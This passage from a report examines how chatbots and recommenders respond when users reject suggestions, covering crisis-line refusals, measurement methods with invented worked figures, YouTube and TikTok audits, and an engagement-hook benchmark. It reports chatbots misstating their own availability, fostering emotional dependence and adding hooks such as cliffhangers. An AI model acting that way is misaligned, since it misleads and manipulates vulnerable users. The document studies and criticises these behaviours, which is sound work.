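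An assistant has a much better reason to repeat safety advice when the danger changes. If a user declines a crisis line and later discloses an intention to act, that disclosure is the kind of new information that would justify repeating any other suggestion. The audit couldn't test this because each user disclosed only one level of severity and then stuck to the refusal script.

### Asking what stands in the way

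An assistant can ask what makes a recommendation hard to accept instead of repeating it. Gatekeeper training teaches ordinary people how to help someone at risk of suicide, including how to persuade the person to get help. Nepal and colleagues suggest that chatbots could borrow from this training by asking about obstacles and helping to overcome them.

Of the 8,818 chatbot replies that urged the user to seek outside help, only 173 (2.0%) asked what stood in the way. This figure somewhat understates how often the chatbots addressed obstacles, because it excludes replies that guessed at one and answered it, for instance by saying that a service was free and confidential.

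In the script's third refusal, the user said that talking to someone else wouldn't fix the problem, and in the fifth, that nobody had understood them or ever would. The more persistent chatbots could have asked about either statement. Those that stopped at the first refusal never received these lines, but they could have asked why the user preferred talking to a chatbot.

An answer can change what the assistant should recommend:

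| What the user says | What the assistant could suggest |
|---|---|
| "I can't talk out loud, my family will hear" | A crisis service that takes text messages |
| "Last time they sent the police" | A trusted friend, or a service that explains when it involves the police |
| "I can't afford a therapist" | Free or low-cost local services |
| "I don't know what I'd say" | Writing the first sentence together |

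The assistant would have learned none of this by repeating its original recommendation. One professional in Tang and colleagues' study suggested asking whether the person would be more likely to use a phone line or a text line. The aim was to remind people that they could choose, but a user who has refused both may take the question as another attempt to persuade them.

The assistant can also suggest something the refusal didn't cover. A user who won't talk to anyone else might still agree to put anything they could use to hurt themselves out of reach. This could make the next few hours safer, though it isn't a substitute for human help. GPT-5.6 Luna gave this kind of advice in 97.3% of its replies to refusals, while Grok 4.7 never did.

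Asking about obstacles can also become pressure, because a user who hears "Why not?" after every refusal has to keep defending the decision. Another professional proposed that a chatbot could ask people who they had called, since someone attached to the chatbot wouldn't want to disappoint it. That might get some people to make a call, but it relies on the same sense of obligation as the companion app that told departing users "I exist solely for you".

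No study has yet tested whether a chatbot's questions about obstacles lead more people to get help. Nepal and colleagues note that programs that encourage people to seek help have improved their attitudes but not, on average, their behavior. Still, asking about obstacles once seems better than repeating the recommendation, because the assistant can learn something about why the user refused even from an unhelpful answer.

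### Facts that remain true

A refusal gives the assistant a reason to stop making a recommendation, but the facts behind the recommendation are still true. For example, if the assistant suggests finding another driver because the user's tablets can cause drowsiness, the user can decline the suggestion, but the tablets can still cause drowsiness.

Suppose a user plans to drive after taking tablets that impair driving, and replies "I'll be fine" when the assistant suggests finding another driver. The assistant can stop suggesting one, but it shouldn't agree that the user will be fine, because it has no grounds for thinking so. If the user then asks, "What time should I set off?", the assistant should mention the tablets again, since the answer depends on when they wear off. If the user asks how to wrap a mirror, mentioning the tablets would only repeat the advice.

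Newsroom America reports that the new Model Spec has a section on using conversations and memories to understand what people want. When an assistant stores a memory of a refusal, it should record what happened, as in "Declined a crisis line on 3 June". A note that reads "Don't mention crisis lines" turns one refusal into a permanent rule and could keep the number from the user in a later crisis.

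When a chatbot in the audit dropped the recommendation, it often also dropped true statements about itself. After a user turned down outside help, Claude Opus 5 asked about the user's safety but also said, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." A chatbot can't sit with someone or check on them the next morning, and a person deciding whether to rely on it needs to know that.

Chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. The correlation was strong (−0.80, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship), but the measure of how often chatbots presented themselves this way was one of the study's weakest. When four language models judged the same replies, the one used in the study found this kind of language in 35.0% of them, while Claude Opus 5 found it in 14.5% of those it could classify.

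An AI assistant can be honest about its limits without constantly referring people elsewhere. Gemini 3.1 Pro urged people to seek outside help in 43.9% of its replies to refusals but acknowledged its limits in 70.8%. An assistant that has stopped recommending a crisis line can still say that it can't send help, and give the number immediately if the user asks for it.

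## Measuring whether a system respects rejection

The acceptance rate doesn't show whether an assistant respects rejection, because that depends on what the assistant does after a user rejects a suggestion. Suppose the email assistant suggests closings in 1,000 emails and users accept 300. The acceptance rate is 30% whether the assistant dropped the 700 rejected closings or suggested each one again in the next email.

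The acceptance rate also rises when an assistant makes only obvious suggestions. If it offers closings in just 100 emails to strangers and users accept 90, the rate triples to 90%, but users lose 210 closings they would have accepted. In their survey of proactive agents, Tang and colleagues add that a high rate can come from choosing easy users or from persuasive defaults.

### Careless acceptance

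Some people accept suggestions without checking them. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured this in *To Tab or Not to Tab* with Clover, a code completion tool that occasionally makes a deliberately wrong suggestion. For example, a student who needs a counter to go up might see a line that makes it go down. Accepting the line counts as failing an attention check.

The data came from 55 students in an introductory programming course, who had an hour to solve one problem. Students who more often pressed Tab to accept a suggestion and left it unchanged also failed more of the checks. The correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean that the two rankings of students were identical. The correlation is partly built into the measures, because accepting a wrong line raises both numbers. Counting only ordinary suggestions when measuring acceptance would remove this overlap.

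Students who failed more checks tended to do slightly worse on the problem (correlation −0.17), but a correlation this weak could be due to chance in such a small group. The study is stronger evidence that frequent acceptance can be careless than that carelessness harmed the students' work.

The acceptance rate in Clover's logs also depends heavily on what counts as acceptance. On average, a student pressed Tab and left the suggestion alone 17.1 times, and pressed Tab and then immediately edited or deleted it 18.3 times. Counting every press of Tab would therefore about double the number of acceptances. Students also typed out a suggestion by hand 71 times in total, and a simpler log would record those suggestions as ignored.

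### Five measures

The measures below track what happens to a suggestion after the user rejects it. Suppose a tester runs 100 conversations and rejects the same suggestion every time it appears. The assistant repeats it in 60 conversations after the first rejection, in 30 after the second, in 6 after the third and in none after the fourth.

| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition rate after the nth rejection | conversations with another attempt after rejection n ÷ conversations that reached rejection n | 60%, 50%, 20%, 0% |
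| Rejections until the system stops | total rejections ÷ conversations | (100 + 60 + 30 + 6) ÷ 100 = 1.96 |
| Return after a change of topic | conversations where it comes back ÷ conversations where it had stopped before the change | 25 ÷ 100 = 25% |
| Disguised repetition | repeats in new words ÷ all repeats | 72 ÷ 96 = 75% |
| Useful suggestions wrongly withheld | useful occasions when the system stays silent ÷ all useful occasions | 40 ÷ 100 = 40% |

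Users had to reject the suggestion 1.96 times on average, but 40 users had to reject it only once and six had to do it four times. If a test ends while the system is still repeating itself, as some of Nepal and colleagues' conversations did after ten refusals, the average is only a lower bound on the number of rejections needed.

The last measure is necessary because an assistant that never suggests anything would score perfectly on the first four. To calculate it, the tester has to create situations where the rejected suggestion has become useful, such as an email to a solicitor or news that the sister's van has broken down. The tester should also run the same situations without an earlier rejection. If the assistant stays silent in 10% of those and 40% of the ones that follow a rejection, the rejection accounts for 30 percentage points of the silence.

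All five measures are shares or averages per conversation, so they don't show how often a person is bothered. Tang and colleagues recommend also counting false interventions per hour of use. If someone rejects 200 suggestions a week, an agent that repeats itself after 5% of rejections still produces ten unwanted repeats.

### A controlled test

An assistant may drop a suggestion for reasons unrelated to the rejection, so a test needs a comparison. Suppose researchers run 400 conversations with an assistant that helps people write emails. In each, the assistant writes a formal closing for an email to a friend, and the user later asks for help with a second email to that friend.

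In 200 conversations, the user dismisses the first closing. The other 200 match them in every other way, but a deliberate fault keeps the first closing off the screen, so the user can't respond to it. The closing recurs in the second message in 120 of the conversations with a dismissal and 150 of those without one. The ratio is

(120 ÷ 200) ÷ (150 ÷ 200) = 0.6 ÷ 0.75 = 0.8

The dismissal reduced repetition by only a fifth. The closing disappeared in 80 conversations with a dismissal, but also in 50 without one. Without the comparison group, the researchers might have attributed all 80 disappearances to the dismissals.

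A comparison group of users who accepted the first closing would be less suitable because acceptance may encourage the assistant to repeat a closing. This would lower the ratio even if the assistant ignored dismissals.

The 95% uncertainty interval for the ratio comes from its natural logarithm:

ln 0.8 ± 1.96 × √(1/120 − 1/200 + 1/150 − 1/200) = −0.223 ± 0.139

Converting back gives a range of 0.70 to 0.92, so the dismissal probably reduced repetition by 8% to 30%. With the same percentages but only 20 conversations in each group, the interval would be 0.52 to 1.24, and the researchers wouldn't be able to tell whether dismissals had any effect.

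Matching can narrow the interval if the researchers analyze the conversations as pairs. If the closing recurs in both conversations in 110 pairs, the interval narrows to 0.72–0.89.

The researchers could then repeat the test with other forms of rejection. These results are also invented:

| What the user did with the first closing | Closing recurred | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw it (comparison group) | 150 of 200 | – | – |
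| Ignored it | 141 of 200 | 0.94 | 0.83 to 1.06 |
| Dismissed it | 120 of 200 | 0.80 | 0.70 to 0.92 |
| Replaced it with "Thanks, speak soon" | 60 of 200 | 0.40 | 0.32 to 0.50 |

This assistant responds most to edits, which is sensible because they are the strongest evidence. The result for ignored closings is consistent with no effect. Having no effect would be reasonable if the closing appeared in a panel the user rarely looks at, but less so if it filled the screen.

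A low ratio isn't always good when the stakes are higher. Suppose the user has dismissed a warning that their tablets cause drowsiness. The researchers could follow the dismissal with either "What time should I set off?" or "How do I wrap a mirror?" A good assistant would have a ratio near 1 for the first question, because the answer depends on the tablets, and near 0 for the second. Averaging the two ratios would hide whether the assistant could tell the questions apart.

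### Mozilla's audit of YouTube

Ricks and McCrosky (2022) ran a test like this on YouTube from outside the company. In *Does This Button Work?*, a report for the nonprofit Mozilla, they examined the buttons YouTube offers for rejecting recommendations. Clicking one is explicit feedback, which should be easier for a system to respect than a quiet rejection.

Volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly assigned each person to one of six groups. For five groups, it added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video. In four of these, each group's button sent YouTube a different signal: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or an instruction to remove the video from the viewing history. In the fifth, the comparison group, the button sent nothing. The sixth group had no extra button.

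Mozilla's *Quantitative study* covered 22,722 people between December 2021 and June 2022. Of these, 6,147 rejected at least one video, and together they rejected 30,314. The researchers paired each rejected video with later recommendations to the same person. Research assistants then judged 44,434 pairs, calling a recommendation bad if it was too similar to the rejected video.

The table gives the share of judged pairs that were bad. The figures come from Tubefilter (2022), which mistakenly describes them as shares of participants. The last column gives the reduction compared with the group whose button did nothing, as reported by Gizmodo. These reductions differ slightly from those calculated from the rounded shares.

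| What the button sent | Bad recommendations | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39% | – |
| "Dislike" | 35% | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 35% | 11% |
| Remove from history | 28% | 29% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 22% | 43% |

Even the best button prevented less than half of the bad recommendations. The 39% rate comes from pairs that the researchers mostly chose based on how similar a model predicted they would be, so it doesn't show how often YouTube's recommendations were bad overall. When the researchers used the model to estimate the rate across all pairs, it was about 2.3% in the comparison group. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* argues that comparisons between groups remain valid, although choosing pairs this way could also have distorted the size of the reductions.

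YouTube objected to the standard. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. A person who rejects one horror video may still want others, so some recommendations Mozilla counted as bad may have been welcome. Random assignment should make such cases about equally common in every group, which helps when comparing the groups.

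The audit also found that people rejected more videos when rejecting them was easier. Those with the extra button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for those without it. The difference was statistically significant only when the researchers left out the heaviest users of the controls, which lowered the rates to 50 and 23. A company whose controls are hard to find will therefore record fewer rejections, and may mistake the low count for satisfaction.

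### Later audits

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) reported a very different result for "Not interested". The study used 140 automated accounts in August 2022. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, such as right-wing politics, and then tried 40 times to get rid of that topic, using the same method each time.

Clicking "Not interested" cut the topic's share of homepage recommendations by an average of 88%. "Don't recommend channel" cut it by 49%, mostly by removing the chosen channels while similar ones remained. No method significantly reduced the topic's share of recommendations beside a playing video. Mozilla had also found the buttons less effective there.

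The two audits measured different things. The Mozilla volunteers who rejected anything turned down an average of about five videos each, on any subject, and went on using YouTube normally. Liu and colleagues' automated accounts repeatedly rejected one subject and did little else. Their results show what a very persistent user could achieve, while Mozilla's figures are closer to what people got in practice. In a survey that accompanied the automated test, 44% of US adults who used YouTube didn't know that "Not interested" existed.

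Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran a similar test on TikTok's mobile app, using a method close to the matched conversations above. They recorded the data one account sent TikTok about the videos it watched, then sent the same data from new accounts. The new accounts then had the same history but could behave differently from that point on.

In one test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos shown to cloned accounts that kept watching them, 16% for clones that skipped them, and 4.75% for clones that pressed "Not Interested". Relative to the clones that kept watching, the ratios are 0.52 for skipping, a quiet rejection, and 0.16 for the button. Each figure comes from only two accounts, but the button also did significantly better than skipping in 10 of 15 later runs covering cooking, fitness and sports betting.

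Kaplan and colleagues then had some accounts reject the topic for 200 videos before watching it again. Among accounts that had rejected it by skipping, the topic returned in all five cooking runs, four of the five fitness runs and two of the five betting runs. The researchers call this a relapse. Watching cooking videos is a reason to recommend more of them, so a relapse isn't clear evidence that the system failed to respect the rejection. But for someone trying to avoid betting, watching again in a moment of weakness could undo the earlier rejections.

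Results like these can go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that earlier audits were hard to reproduce and that their findings held only for a short time. If a system changes every few weeks, audits of it have to be practical to repeat.

### Engagement hooks

Chatbots can also press people to continue without repeating a suggestion. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this as part of a wider benchmark of social behavior. It defines an engagement hook as anything a chatbot does, beyond meeting the user's request, to prolong a conversation, bring the user back later or make them emotionally dependent on it. Examples include withholding information as a cliffhanger, saying "I was waiting for you", promising to be always available, and adding affection to a factual answer.

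The benchmark, first released in May 2026, contains 969 opening messages. Of these, 322 came from real ChatGPT users, and language models rewrote the rest from real messages. Each model writes one reply per message, and Claude Opus 4.6 checks it for the kinds of bad behavior the message tends to provoke. A single hook of any kind counts as a violation, so a reply with one warm sign-off scores the same as one with three cliffhangers.

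By September, the researchers had tested 26 models. Across all nine kinds of behavior, violations ranged from 13.8% of checks for Grok 4.7 to 67.3% for Grok 3, which is 19 months older. Grok 4.7 also had the lowest rate of hooks. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 more time to reason only reduced its hooks from 36.3% of the relevant checks to 34.1%.

The figures for hooks depend heavily on the judge. Claude Opus 4.6 found hooks in 49.3% of the replies it checked for them, while GPT-5.4 found them in 79.3% of the same replies. In a small comparison with human annotators, Claude agreed with them 82.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 57.5%, while the humans agreed with each other 95% of the time. The verdict on hooks also flipped in 14 of 36 comparisons when the researchers reworded the user's messages without changing their meaning.

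EUDAIMONIA's main test doesn't measure respect for rejection, because the user hasn't turned anything down before the model replies. A further experiment comes closer by having another model play the user for three more exchanges in 270 conversations. When a model's first reply showed one of the nine kinds of behavior, later replies did too in 82.4% of cases, compared with 45.9% when the first reply was clean, a ratio of 1.79. The behavior tends to persist, but the simulated user had no instructions to object to it. Adding "Please stop asking me to come back" to half of the conversations would turn this into a test of rejection.

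### Deciding what counts as a repeat

Every measure of repetition depends on when two suggestions count as the same. Suppose the researchers in the email test score the second message in three ways:

| What counts as a repeat | After a dismissal | Without one | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same sentence | 30 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 0.30 |
| Any formal closing | 120 of 200 | 150 of 200 | 0.80 |
| Any closing | 170 of 200 | 170 of 200 | 1.00 |

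All three ratios could be correct. This assistant has mostly learned to avoid the rejected sentence but not its formality, and it still offers closings as often as before. A company that reported only the first row could truthfully say that a dismissal removes 70% of repetition. Researchers should choose the definition before they see the results, and also report results for at least one narrower and one broader definition.

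A language model can apply the definition to thousands of conversations, but its mistakes usually make a system look less responsive than it is. If the model catches 90% of true repeats and wrongly flags 10% of other replies, true repeat rates of 60% and 75% will appear as 58% and 70%, and their ratio will rise from 0.80 to 0.83.

The bias is harder to predict if the judge can see the rejection, because the judge may then check more closely for repeats. Researchers should show the judge only the two suggestions and have people check a random sample from each group.

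### What short and simulated tests miss

Simulated users make it practical to run the hundreds of conversations needed for a precise estimate. But they show only how the assistant responds to the rejections they were built to make. For example, the simulated coding users described earlier can't represent someone who was annoyed and said nothing.

A simulated user also doesn't get tired of an assistant over several months. Tang and colleagues compared 13 tests and studies of proactive agents. Eleven measured no effects on people, two measured effects within short sessions, and none followed individuals over a longer period. One of the two ran for a semester with 1,508 students, but its records were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't tell which sessions belonged to the same student.

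A short trial can easily miss slow fatigue. If the chance that a user notices a suggestion falls by 2% of its current value each working day, it will be about 10% lower after one week and 70% lower after 60 working days.

The acceptance rate can rise because people give up on the assistant. Suppose every user gets the same number of suggestions, and half the users accept 40% of them while the other half accept 10%. The overall rate is 25%. If everyone in the second group turns the assistant off, the rate rises to 40%, although the suggestions are no better. A long trial should therefore keep counting the people who leave and ask them why they left.

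### What companies would have to share

Mozilla could study YouTube from outside because its extension saw the same recommendations as the user. It recorded which group each person was in, every recommendation with its time and position, and every use of the rejection buttons. Outsiders have no comparable view of suggestions that an email program or a background agent considers and then holds back. To check how such a system handles rejection, they would need the following records:

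- every suggestion the system made or withheld, with the time, the model version and a code for what it would have done for the user
- whether the suggestion was visible, and for how long
- what the user did next, including any later edit or deletion
- the probability with which the system chose to make or withhold each suggestion
- changes to settings, including turning the feature off
- a random identifier that links one person's records over several months

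Researchers can use the probabilities to estimate how a different policy would have performed. Suppose the current system repeats a rejected suggestion 80% of the time and the new one would do so 20% of the time. Researchers weight each recorded choice by its new probability divided by its old one, so each repeat counts as 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 and each silence as 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4.

For a series of decisions, the weights multiply. A user who got three silences in a row counts as 64 users, so a few unusual users can dominate the estimate. The method can't work if the current system never stays silent after a rejection.

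Researchers could do most of this without reading everyone's emails. But the company would assign the codes, and it could hide repetition by giving a reworded suggestion a new code. Outsiders would therefore need to read some of the actual suggestions, perhaps from users who had agreed to share them.

Without such access, independent testing can require a lot of reverse engineering. Kaplan and colleagues had to get around the protection on TikTok's network traffic and work out its undocumented data formats before they could clone an account. Ricks and McCrosky call on YouTube to give researchers better data tools, and on lawmakers to protect those who do this work in the public interest.
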